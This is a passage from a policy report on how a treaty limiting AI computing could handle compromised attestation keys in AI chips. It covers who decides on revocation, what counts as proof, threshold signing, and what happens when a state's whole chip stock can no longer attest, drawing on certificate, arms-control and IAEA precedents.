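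These were the other eight keys from the same ceremony. They were RSA keys, a different type, and the faulty line had not shortened them. On 19 October eMudhra had said they were unaffected because the script had handled them differently. In November it acknowledged that they too had passed through the computer's memory and that it could not show it had followed its own rules for moving keys. The Hacker News counted 195 certificates on the company's list for these intermediates.

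eMudhra revoked the RSA keys because it could not prove that it had handled them properly, although there was no evidence that anyone had copied them. This is a much lower standard than proof of theft, and it suits a system where customers can get a new certificate from someone else. If the same standard were applied to AI chips whose keys cannot be replaced, a gap in the paperwork could put working hardware out of service.

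The company had labelled the first revocation a key compromise, but it gave "cessation of operation" as the reason for this second one. Participants in Mozilla's public discussion asked why, and the anoni.net article reported no reply as of 14 November. The label would matter under a treaty because a compromise, unlike an ordinary retirement, casts doubt on past reports. An operator could give the milder reason to protect a state's record.

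InCommon, a certificate service for American universities, told its members that their issuer under G1 was "no longer viable for public trust". It moved them to a different company, SSL.com, and asked them to replace their certificates by the end of 16 November. The anoni.net article infers that InCommon was also the customer with the 30,800 certificates. If so, the universities had to change issuers twice within a month.

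According to the anoni.net community's reading of the source code, Chrome and Mozilla would phase out G1 by rejecting certificates issued under it after 16 November while still accepting older ones. Microsoft took a harsher approach, scheduling four eMudhra roots to lose default trust on the same day. A cut-off based on issue date spares existing customers, but it is safe only if nobody can backdate a certificate.

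eMudhra (2026) announced on 22 October that it would leave the global website certificate business, five days after the researcher's report. The company's chairman said that the business brought in only 1% of revenue, and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. Greig reports that eMudhra promised to keep its revocation and status services running until every certificate had expired or been replaced. A chip maker that left the market would have to make a similar promise for much longer, since chip certificates can be valid for decades or, in NVIDIA's case, practically forever.

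The Indian government became publicly involved only after the browsers had acted. *Government sets up special team to probe eMudhra security incident* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the technology ministry set up a special team to investigate on 21 October, four days after Chrome's block, and called the impact in India very limited. India's domestic digital signatures were unaffected. If they had depended on the same keys, the ministry would have had a much stronger reason to ask for more time.

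### When public services depend on the keys

Two older cases involved that kind of dependence. In 2011 Dutch government services relied on certificates from DigiNotar, an issuer that had been compromised, so the certificates had to be withdrawn in a way that accommodated those services. Cutting off a compromised issuer at once protects people from forgeries, but it also cuts them off from a genuine public service if that service has no other certificate ready.

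In 2017 a chip flaw affected most of the identity cards in circulation in Estonia. The state suspended the cards' certificates and renewed the keys on existing cards. This is the closest commercial or civil precedent for re-enrolling a large stock of chips, and it was possible because the cards could take on new keys. An AI chip whose only secret is stored in fuses could not recover this way. Estonia could also give new keys to the same cardholders because it had no reason to regard them as the likely attackers.

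### How far these cases apply to a treaty

The Android and eMudhra cases differ most in how many honest users would have suffered from a quick decision:

| Keys | Honest users at risk | Time to act | Who decided | How users recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android batch key | Every phone with the key, possibly 100,000 or more | Usually several days after discovery, longer if many phones are affected | Google | New keys where the phone supports them |
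| eMudhra's eight weak keys | No website certificates in the public logs | 100 minutes for Chrome, under three hours for Firefox | Each browser maker | Little to recover |
| eMudhra's eight RSA keys | Holders of 195 listed certificates | 21 days after the first report | eMudhra, after discussions with browser makers | Replacement certificates |
| eMudhra's G1 root | Customers with certificates under it | Cut-off 30 days after the first report | Each browser maker | Replacement certificates, often from another issuer |

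Operators acted fastest when they controlled the verifying software, could check the evidence themselves and had few honest users to protect. They acted more slowly when people depended on the keys, and Google has made that dependence an explicit part of its policy. The comparison is rough because the eMudhra keys also differed in how obvious the problem was. Anyone could confirm the flaw in the weak keys in a second, whereas the doubts about the RSA keys emerged only from weeks of questions to the company. Even so, AI chips under a treaty would resemble the Android phones more than the weak eMudhra keys, because a state might rely on every chip.

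A treaty would have an advantage over the web because only a few governments and inspectorates would verify reports. Millions of programs check website certificates, and many never learn of a revocation. The treaty's verifiers could agree in advance to check revocation every time and reject a chip when the check fails. They could probably end a long tail like the one that followed the eMudhra case within a day.

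Compromised keys would be much harder to discover under a treaty, because a state that had extracted keys from its own chips would keep them secret. The researcher found eMudhra's weak keys by examining public certificates, and Google finds some leaked Android keys because people post them online. Of Google's methods, analyzing attestations seems the most promising. It could reveal a copied key if, for instance, two reports signed with one chip's key arrived from distant places at the same time. This check works only if each chip has its own key, since thousands of chips may legitimately share a batch key.

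The remedies also depend on the owner being innocent. Google delays some revocations until it has given the affected phones new keys, and Estonia renewed the keys on cards its citizens already held. If State A had extracted the keys of its own AI chips, a delay would let it keep forging reports, and new keys would go to the same people who took the old ones. Other parties would want to inspect the chips, or move them to monitored buildings, before certifying them again. They also could not rely on State A's account of what went wrong. eMudhra had strong commercial reasons to be accurate, yet its first statement about the RSA keys was wrong and went uncorrected for almost three weeks.

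## Who decides on a revocation

Google and the browser makers could revoke keys without asking anyone, because they controlled the software that checked the keys. Under a treaty, one state's accusation could put another state's chips out of service, so the parties would have to agree in advance who decides, on what proof and how quickly. Governments have dealt with parts of this problem in the certificate systems they share for passports, lorries and nuclear test monitoring, and in some arms control agreements, which have rules for acting quickly on a disputed accusation. These precedents show what rules states have been willing to sign. They are weaker evidence of how the rules work in a crisis, because states have rarely used them and none was written for AI chips.

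### Certificate systems that states already share

A modern passport has a chip holding data that the issuing state has signed. Each state has its own root key, which certifies the keys that sign individual passports. Border officers abroad need every state's certificates and revocation lists. Many states exchange these through the Public Key Directory, a database run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.

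Only the issuing state can revoke its passport-signing keys, and it needs neither proof nor anyone's consent. ICAO distributes the revocation lists but does not decide what goes on them. ICAO's passport standard, Doc 9303, requires the state to distribute a new list within 48 hours of a revocation, and at least every 90 days. If a state will not revoke a key that other states believe is stolen, each can stop trusting that key at its own borders, where officers can still examine the printed passport.

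Letting each state revoke its own signing keys suits passports because a leaked key mostly hurts the state that owns it. Criminals can use the key to forge that state's passports, so the state has good reason to revoke it quickly. But a state that had extracted keys from its own AI chips would want those keys to stay valid.

The tachograph system gives more power to a central body. A tachograph is a device in a lorry that records driving and rest times, and digital models sign their records so that inspectors in other countries can check them. The AETR, a UN agreement on drivers' hours, uses a three-level certificate chain. A European root key certifies national keys, which certify the keys in vehicles and drivers' cards. The European Commission runs the root authority.

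*Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* (Bishop and Nordvik, 2009) sets out who can revoke a national certificate. A state can ask for its own certificate to be revoked. The root authority must also revoke a certificate "on reasonable suspicion of compromise" of the secret key. The policy does not require the state's consent, define reasonable suspicion, or set a deadline. The detailed procedure is in a second, restricted document that the root authority shares with national authorities. A state must take complaints about the root authority's services to another part of the Commission.

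The root authority can also put pressure on a state without revoking anything. States may use a national key for at most two years before they need a new one certified, and the authority provides its service only if audit reports arrive on time. Certification can take a month, so the policy requires each state to have a recovery plan that does not depend on how fast the authority responds. These rules were still in use in February 2025, when the root authority approved the Netherlands' national policy under them (ERCA, *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs*).

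In nuclear test monitoring, as under a chip treaty, the state that hosts the equipment may be the one that cheats. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its network of about 300 stations already monitors for explosions and airborne radioactive material. The stations sign their data so that other states can tell whether the host has altered it. The treaty organisation's provisional secretariat in Vienna issues certificates for the station keys and can withdraw them. The treaty refers only to "agreed data authentication procedures" and sets no standard of proof or deadline for revoking a key. Under the treaty, the secretariat processes the data, but each state judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

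| System | Who can revoke | Proof required | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passports | The issuing state, for its own keys | None | New list within 48 hours |
| Tachographs | The European root authority, for national keys | Reasonable suspicion of compromise, or the state's own request | No deadline in the published policy |
| Test ban monitoring | The secretariat, for station keys | None set in the treaty | None set in the treaty |

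Losing one monitoring station does limited damage because many stations detect a large explosion, but no other chip can replace an AI chip's report of what it computed.

In the 1980s Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, studied the further risk that a state monitoring tests might forge data to incriminate the host. He proposed that several parties each sign the data with their own equipment, so that no party could forge it alone. A similar arrangement could make revocation less urgent for AI chips. If a report also needed a signature from a device that inspectors controlled, one extracted key would not be enough to forge it.

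### How the tachograph system became a political dispute

The Commission's role in the AETR was uncertain from the start. UNECE's *Implementation of the AETR* (2006), a project plan circulated by the UN's regional commission for Europe, pointed out that the EU's agreement on keys did not legally cover countries outside the EU. Those countries could not issue tachograph cards without a root authority. The plan proposed using the EU's root authority from 2007 to 2010, possibly with the AETR's UN secretariat deciding which national bodies could apply for keys. If political problems arose, the parties could hire a private operator through an international tender.

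The Commission took on the work under a memorandum of understanding signed in 2009, which the two sides renewed several times, most recently until 31 May 2024. By then it had suspended certification for Russia and Belarus over the war in Ukraine. According to *Council Decision (EU) 2024/2566* (2024), both countries questioned the Commission's role, which made another renewal "highly unlikely". The dispute put certification at risk for 14 other countries.

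To solve this, the EU proposed an amendment naming the Commission as root authority, but only for parties against which the EU had not adopted measures to protect its essential security interests. The parties can adopt the amendment by a majority of those present and voting. The agreement has 52 parties, including all the EU's members, according to the Council of the European Union's *Beschluss des Rates zur Festlegung des Standpunkts*, so the EU could pass the amendment with its own 27 votes even if every party attended. Reform.news' *Belarus and Russia Working on an Alternative to the European System* reports that the two countries are developing their own system for monitoring drivers' hours.

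The Commission suspended a service but did not revoke the countries' existing keys, and nobody suggested that the keys had been stolen. Still, the case shows that a root authority with foreign policy interests can exclude a state without a vote of the parties, and that the excluded state may respond by leaving the shared system. A chip treaty could lose its common verification system in the same way, even if every earlier revocation had been justified.

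### Possible deciders for AI chips

The chip vendor could probably act fastest, since it knows the hardware and may already run the status service. But it has commercial reasons to hesitate, because a mass revocation publicizes a flaw and angers customers. Neither Intel nor AMD announced any revocations in its notice on TEE.fail. A vendor is also subject to the laws of its home country, whose government might order it to revoke a rival's keys or leave an ally's alone.

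The owner should at least be able to request a revocation, as a state can in the tachograph system, because the owner may be the first to know that a chip has gone missing. But a cheating owner will not report itself, so a treaty could not rely on owners alone.

At the other extreme, each verifying state could decide for itself. The AETR works partly this way for defective tachograph models. Only the country that approved a model can withdraw the approval. Another country that finds a general defect can notify the approving country and, in the meantime, ban the model's sale and installation on its own territory. If the approving country disputes the defect, the two must try to reach an agreement, but nobody can decide for them. Under the EU's equivalent rules, if talks had not settled the dispute after four months, the Commission had to step in and then had six months to decide. UNECE warned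 that, without such an arbiter, a dispute could lead to an unjustified ban on sound equipment.

Verifying states will keep some power over revocation under any treaty. The parties can require State B to count a report as valid, but they cannot make its government believe it. They jointly decide the legal consequences, such as whether State A has met its reporting duty when State B rejects its reports, and whether State C must reject them too.

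A treaty secretariat could examine secret evidence more easily than a conference of diplomats and could act within hours, but it would depend on governments for money, staff and access to sites. A vote of the parties would have more political authority, but states would be tempted to vote with their allies, whatever the evidence.

An automatic rule would avoid such bargaining. It might revoke any key once someone proves that the key is in circulation. But anyone able to produce that proof could then trigger a revocation. If State B had copied keys from State A's chips during shipment, it could take those chips out of service whenever it liked.

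| Decider | Who could abuse the power | Who could block a revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | The vendor or its home government | The vendor or its home government |
| State that owns the chips | The owner, by disowning its past reports | The owner, by doing nothing |
| Each verifying state | Any verifier, by rejecting honest reports | Nobody |
| Treaty secretariat | Its leaders, or states with influence over them | States that control its budget or access |
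| Vote of the parties | A bloc with enough votes | A bloc large enough to deny the required majority |
| Automatic rule | Anyone who can produce the trigger | Anyone who can suppress the evidence, usually the owner |

The treaty could combine these options. An automatic rule might handle cases where anyone can check the proof that a key was compromised, and a vote might decide cases that need judgement.

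### What counts as proof

The test from the eMudhra case, signing a message with the compromised key, needs more care for an AI chip because the chip itself holds the key and will sign reports on request. An accuser with secret access to the chip could pass off its signature as one made with a copied key. The test could run as follows:

1. The accuser names the chip whose key it says is in circulation.
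2. Inspectors switch the chip off and watch it.
3. A neutral official picks a random number and puts it in a message.
4. The accuser returns the signed message within a few minutes.
5. Every party checks the signature against the chip's public key.

If the signature is valid, a copy of the key exists outside the chip, because the chip was switched off. If inspectors cannot get to the chip, the official could choose a message in a format that the chip's approved firmware never signs. This is slightly weaker proof, because compromised firmware might sign anything. If all the chips in a batch share a key, inspectors would have to switch off every one of them, and the test still would not show which one leaked the key.

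The test does not show who took the key or when. State A may have extracted it to forge reports, but a criminal could have stolen it, or State B's spies could have taken it from the data centre. Since anyone with a copy could forge reports, the test is enough to justify revoking the key, but not to find that State A broke the treaty. Keeping the two decisions separate would let the parties revoke a key quickly without first agreeing on who was to blame.

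An accuser may also have reasons to keep quiet. If State B took the test, it would be admitting that it had the key, and State A would want to know how State B got it.

Other evidence leaves more room for dispute:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature while the chip is off | A copy of the key exists | Who made the copy, and when |
| Reports from one chip's key in two distant places at once | Someone is using a copy or relaying reports | Which report is genuine |
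| A chip with an opened package | Someone tampered with it | Whether they obtained the key |
| A published attack on the chip model | Extraction is possible | Whether anyone has done it to these chips |
| An intelligence report | Depends on the source | Almost everything, for states that cannot see the source |

Intelligence is the hardest kind of evidence to use. Suppose an engineer in State A tells State B that a government laboratory has extracted the keys of 1,000 chips. If State B publishes the list of chips, State A may be able to work out who had access to it. If State B publishes only the accusation, State C can't tell whether State B made it up. The test ban treaty limits this problem by requiring requests for on-site inspections to rest on technical information, from the monitoring network or from a state's own lawful means such as satellites, so a spy's report alone would not qualify.

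A chip treaty could use intelligence to guide inspections without accepting it as proof. State B might give inspectors 10 serial numbers in confidence, and the inspectors could examine those chips along with 90 picked at random, making it harder for State A to tell which chips B suspected. The inspections would help only if extracting the keys had left traces, which a software attack may not do.

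### Two rules for acting despite disagreement

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. At least three-quarters of all the council's members, or 31 of 41, must vote to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

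Abstentions and absences therefore help the accuser. If both states in the dispute sit on the council, the other 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it. The council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay part of the cost. No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule has not been tried in a serious dispute.

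Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it within 96 hours of the request, so 22 members can block one by not voting for it. But after the inspectors' progress report, which is due within 25 days of approval, the inspection continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it.

The "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took the idea of a default further. The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231, but a state taking part in the deal could start the process of restoring them:

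1. The state notifies the council of what it believes is significant non-performance of the deal.
2. If no council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the council's president must do so.
3. The council votes on a resolution within 30 days of the notification.
4. Unless the resolution passes, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day.

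A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Normally, Russia or China could veto new sanctions on Iran. Under the snapback rule, the vote was on continuing sanctions relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto that, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop sanctions from returning.

France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. The procedure produced a result on schedule even though two permanent members opposed the outcome.

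Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran as legally invalid. States had already disagreed over who could use the procedure for restoring the sanctions in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger it after leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Most Security Council members held that the United States had lost the right to do so, and the council took no action. If parties to a chip treaty disagreed in this way, one group of states could treat a key as revoked while another kept accepting reports signed with it.

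### Suspension first, revocation after review

Acting first and reviewing later is easier to justify for chip keys than for sanctions, because a suspension can be reversed and verifiers can store the chip's reports in the meantime. A treaty could therefore set a low bar for suspending a key and a higher one for revoking it. The following illustrative design borrows from the two agreements.

Any party could request a suspension, which would take effect after 12 hours unless enough of the others voted to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's threshold of three-quarters of all members would not work in a small group. In a treaty with seven parties, it would require six votes, but only five parties could vote once the accuser and accused were excluded, so the others could never stop a suspension. The rule would have to require three-quarters of the eligible voters, or four of five. With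 only the three states in the example fleet, State C alone would decide on an accusation by State B against State A.

States could abuse even a reversible power to suspend chips if its use were unlimited. State B could ask for the suspension of all 500,000 of State A's chips, and file a new request each time a suspension ended. To prevent this, the treaty could cap the number of chips that a single accusation can suspend, perhaps at 1% of the owner's stock, or 5,000 for State A. A request to suspend more, for instance because of a flaw in a whole chip model, would need a vote in favour. The treaty could also require new evidence for a second request about the same chips.

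The treaty must also specify what happens if the review period ends without agreement. If the suspension lapses after 30 days unless the parties vote to revoke, State A can avoid revocation by keeping inspectors away for a month. If the suspension becomes permanent unless the parties vote to restore trust, as under the snapback, the accuser has the advantage. If each party could also veto restoration, State B could make any suspension permanent on its own. That would be a severe power to give one state, because owners may be unable to replace a revoked key.

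The default could instead depend on whether the owner cooperates. The 30 days would start only when inspectors gained access to the chips, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless they found evidence of compromise. State A would then gain nothing by delaying the inspectors. State B could not extend the suspension by refusing to reveal its sources, because the outcome would depend on what the inspectors found.

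Most of this procedure could be skipped if someone presented a valid signature made with a copied key as evidence. Every party can check the signature, so the key could be revoked automatically, and the review would need to consider only when the key was stolen and who was responsible. An intelligence report could support a short suspension and an inspection, but not a revocation.

### The arithmetic of joint signing

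A vote to revoke a key has no effect on verifiers until someone signs the new revocation list. If a single company or government holds the signing key, it can ignore the vote or revoke keys without one. A threshold signature prevents this by dividing the signing key into shares held by n parties, any t of whom can sign together. Verifiers check the resulting signature like any other.

Any t parties can impose a revocation. If b parties refuse to sign, n − b remain, and the revocation fails when n − b is smaller than t. The smallest group that can block is therefore n − t + 1. For seven parties:

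| Signatures required (t) | Parties that can impose | Parties that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to n + 1, here eight, so raising t to protect against wrongful revocation makes blocking easier by the same amount. An alliance of three can neither impose nor block a revocation when t = 4, but when t = 5 it can block every revocation of its members' keys. Barring the accused state from signing does not change this, because it would refuse to sign anyway. Either way, the accused state needs three allies to block a revocation when t = 4 and two when t = 5.

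Suspending a key could take fewer signatures than revoking it, perhaps two instead of five. The parties would also have to choose a threshold for lifting a suspension. If that took five signatures as well, two states could impose a suspension and three could keep it in force indefinitely by refusing to sign, which would bring back the snapback's bias in favour of the accuser.

Ansari found that proposals to share control over AI chips among several states are still only concepts. The survey covers powers to disable chips remotely and to approve large training runs, which raise the same problem of control. Ansari argues that the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would not accept one party holding so much leverage. Ansari reports that researchers have suggested requiring consensus among several jurisdictions but have not designed such a scheme in detail. For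 joint approval of training runs, Ansari knows of no prototype and lists open questions, including how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys and what to do when one does not respond.

If a revocation needs every party's signature, one unresponsive signatory can leave a stolen key in use. The same requirement is cautious for training runs, because a missing signature stops the run. If the treaty required all seven signatures for a revocation, one broken signing device could block it, whereas requiring only five (t = 5) would allow for two broken devices.

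*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small technical model of what more detailed rules might look like. In its system, a committee of servers with different protected processors decides which of its own members to trust. The servers use Intel's SGX and TDX and a Chinese equivalent, Hygon's CSV. The committee has 3f + 1 members, is designed to withstand the compromise of up to f of them, and needs 2f + 1 votes for a decision. A committee of seven can therefore tolerate two compromised members and needs five votes, as in the t = 5 row of the table.

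Each member is trusted, revoked or expired. A trusted member has presented a recent, valid attestation. A revoked member has a known vulnerable version or unapproved code. An expired member has failed to provide fresh evidence, and the committee can quarantine it without finding that it did anything wrong. A status like "expired" would suit a state whose chips stop reporting for unknown reasons.

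No single member can remove another. Removal works as follows:

1. A member submits an accusation with the signed message that it considers a violation and the rule that the message broke.
2. The committee's current leader checks the signature and the rule.
3. If the accusation holds up, the accused joins a list of suspects. If not, the accuser does.
4. The leader proposes removing the suspects and attaches the evidence.
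5. The other members check the proposal for themselves, and it takes effect only if enough of them approve.

If the leader omits evidence or sends conflicting proposals, the members reject the proposals and a new leader takes over. A removed member can return after installing a fix, if the others verify its new attestation. In a test with seven servers of mixed types, changing the committee's membership took about 5.5 seconds.

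The penalty for a failed accusation works because the committee accepts only evidence that every member can check. Under a treaty, the same penalty would discourage states from making accusations based on correct intelligence that they could not share. For such accusations, the Chemical Weapons Convention's milder penalty seems more suitable: the accuser may have to pay part of the inspection costs.

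The committee also depends on the processor vendors, because it learns of vulnerable versions from lists they publish. Xu and colleagues note that attestation cannot detect an undisclosed flaw. A vendor that did not disclose a flaw could therefore leave compromised members in place even if the committee voted carefully.

The design also assumes that different types of processor do not fail together. Three of the seven servers in the test used Intel TDX, so a single flaw in TDX could have compromised three members, one more than the committee could tolerate. Governments' votes are also linked. If three of a treaty's seven parties were allies, they could block any revocation that needed five signatures, however strong the evidence.

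## A state whose whole chip stock can no longer attest

A revocation that follows every agreed step can still leave a party with no chips that can attest. Suppose all of State C's 200,000 chips are the same model. Researchers publish a flaw that exposes the secret fused into any chip of that model, and the treaty parties withdraw trust from the model. State C's chips still work, but none can attest.

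There is no treaty precedent for a state whose entire chip stock can no longer attest. The closest evidence comes from treaty law, from nuclear inspectors who lost track of uranium, and from proposals for checking AI computing without relying on chip keys. The law and the inspection records come from real cases, but those cases involved dams and centrifuges. Engineers have built only parts of what the proposals describe.

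### Why the loss can fall on one state

State C might depend on one model because export controls leave it a single supplier, because its engineers wrote all their software for that model, or because it makes its own chips to avoid relying on foreign companies. A domestic design concentrates the risk most, since no other state uses it or has a selfish reason to argue for leniency. By contrast, if State A owns 100,000 chips of each of five models, revoking one model's keys affects only 20% of its stock.

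*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests giving each buyer a random selection of devices, so that nobody can predictably buy a whole compromised batch. This would not help State C, because every chip of the model has the flaw. A treaty could limit any one model to half of a state's stock, which would leave State C with 100,000 chips that can still attest. But a state under export controls may have no second supplier.

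### Failing to prove compliance

Once the chip model's attestation keys are revoked, neither an honest State C nor a cheating one can attest, so the missing reports are not evidence of cheating. If State B put the chance that State C was cheating at 10% before the revocation, it should still put it at 10% the day after.

Refusing inspectors is different, because a cheating state has more to hide. Suppose a cheating state would refuse with 80% probability and an honest one, worried about its secrets, with 20%. After a refusal, State B should raise its estimate of the probability of cheating from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Neither rule should apply to State C if it admits inspectors.

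The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, has had to report such findings. It tries to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record, drawn from cameras, seals and visits, of what happened to material and equipment between inspections. In recent years, it has struggled longest to do this in Iran.

In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, but it let the IAEA's cameras keep running. The recordings stayed in Iran under seal, so that inspectors could use them to fill the gap in their records if Iran returned to the deal. That summer, after a reported attack on a centrifuge workshop, Iran removed four cameras. When inspectors saw them in September, the data storage from one was missing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious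 Concerns About Monitoring*.

In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of the monitoring equipment that the deal had added. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) estimated that inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations if they reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks and the old recordings stayed sealed. Inspectors did not get the equipment back, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported that the agency had permanently lost continuity of knowledge on centrifuges.

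By then the IAEA had also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Israel and the United States bombed several Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. As of 13 November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites, and the IAEA did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

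The IAEA has consistently distinguished what it has found from what it does not know. Most of the wording below comes from its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board. The last column applies each type of finding to State C.

| What the IAEA reported about Iran | Type of finding | Equivalent for State C |
|---|---|---|
| An estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, as of 13 June 2025 | Last known position | What the chips had computed up to the last trusted report |
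| It "cannot verify" the size of the stockpile | No current knowledge | Inspectors cannot verify what the chips have computed since |
| Without access, it could not conclude "that there had been no diversion" | Compliance not shown | Inspectors cannot conclude that no forbidden training took place |
| Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material constitute "non-compliance" | Violation of a duty to cooperate | Applies only if State C obstructs inspectors |

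The IAEA has not reported that Iran diverted the missing uranium to a weapon, and Iran's critics have mostly avoided claiming that it did. The European Union has expressed concern about "possible diversion". In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", which is a complaint about access (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

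A finding that compliance is unproven can still have consequences. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the IAEA's board report Iran to the UN Security Council, without having to find a diversion of nuclear material, if it finds that the agency cannot verify that there was none. The board made that finding on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran, and separately found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating.

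The comparison with State C is imperfect, because Iran could end much of the uncertainty by granting access, whereas State C cannot restore its keys. A chip treaty could give State C a neutral status, such as "unverified", require it to accept other checks, and count only a refusal of those checks against it.

Those checks would need a baseline. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned in 2022 that nobody can enter an agreement "without knowing what your baseline is" (quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation). State C's last trusted report could serve as the baseline. But if attackers could have exploited the flaw since the chips went on sale, none of its reports is reliable, and inspectors would have to start by physically counting the chips.

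### When the law excuses a state

Iran argues that others caused the gap. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador later argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Neither position is a court ruling.

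State C could try two legal arguments. One is impossibility of performance, under Article 61 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 61 lets a party leave a treaty after the "permanent disappearance or destruction" of an object that the treaty cannot work without (English text in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1987). If the impossibility is temporary, the party may only suspend the treaty. It may do neither if its own breach caused the impossibility.

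State C's chips still exist, so it would have to argue that the "object" that disappeared was their ability to attest. Hungary tried a similar argument before the International Court of Justice in 1997, in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It claimed that the object of their treaty, a joint investment compatible with protecting the environment, no longer existed. The court did not decide whether such an arrangement could be an "object". It held that the treaty already let the parties adjust the project by negotiation (passage reproduced in *Hungary also relied on the principle of the impossibility of performance*, 2009). It added that, if joint operation was no longer possible, this was originally because Hungary had not done most of its share of the work.

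If a chip treaty provides for inspections when attestation fails, State C will find it hard to claim that performance is impossible. Article 61 would also give State C the wrong remedy, because leaving the treaty would free it from limits on AI that it can still obey. State C only needs relief from the duty to send valid reports.

Force majeure, the other argument, suits that need better because it excuses a breach and leaves the treaty in force. Under Article 23 of the rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, it applies only when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes performance "materially impossible". Added difficulty or expense is not enough, as an arbitration tribunal held against France in the *Rainbow Warrior* case in 1990. The state must resume performance once the obstacle is gone, and it may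 still owe compensation.

The excuse fails if the situation is due to the state's own conduct or if the state accepted the risk. The outcome for State C therefore depends on who caused the loss:

| Cause | Impossibility (Article 61) | Force majeure (Article 23) |
|---|---|---|
| State C extracted keys | Barred if the extraction breached the treaty or another obligation to a party | Barred, because its own conduct caused the loss |
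| A third party extracted keys | Not barred, unless State C breached a duty to guard the chips | Possible, unless the loss was due to State C's poor security |
| The vendor's design failed | Not barred, but State C must still show that an essential object is gone | Possible, unless State C accepted the risk of a flaw |

The test under Article 61 is whether the state broke an obligation, while the test for force majeure is only whether the state's conduct caused the problem. This difference matters for the first row because, if the treaty did not prohibit owners from extracting keys, State C could copy keys for "research" and argue that it had breached nothing. The treaty should therefore explicitly ban owners from extracting keys.

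The vendor's failure may not excuse State C. If the treaty has detailed rules on revocation, its parties expected keys to leak, so State C could hardly call a leak unforeseen. If the treaty also makes each state responsible for the hardware it chooses, State C has accepted the risk. State ownership of a domestic vendor does not by itself make the company's mistake the government's conduct, but a government that directed the chip's design could not easily claim that the flaw was beyond its control.

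The parties may not know the cause for months, and there may be more than one. At the Iranian workshop, for example, an attack damaged the cameras and some of the data then went missing. It would make sense to decide immediately how State C's chips may be used and to settle fault later. The finding on fault could then determine who pays for inspections and whether other states may take countermeasures.

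### Other ways to check the chips

State C has several fallbacks. The costs below use the earlier price of $30,000 per chip, which puts the state's stock at $6 billion. Most of the delays are rough estimates.

| Fallback | Cost to State C | Delay | What others can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing or powering down | About $3.3 million a day in idle chips | Days | The counted chips are not working |
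| On-site inspection | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year | Days to weeks | Where the chips are, and whether anyone has opened them |
| Power and network monitoring, with re-run samples | $60 million to $600 million, if designers meet their target | Weeks or months as a target | Whether declared work is genuine |
| Supervised re-enrolment | Inspectors' time and lost computing | Months | Attestations count again, if the chips can take new keys |
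| Replacement | $6 billion | Possibly years | Attestations from the new chips |

**Powering down** the chips is the quickest option to verify. State C's chips draw up to 700 watts each and 140 megawatts in total, so a meter on the supply line would reveal any large group that started up again. Inspectors would still have to count and seal the chips, since State C could otherwise move some to another building. The daily cost assumes a chip has a useful life of five years.

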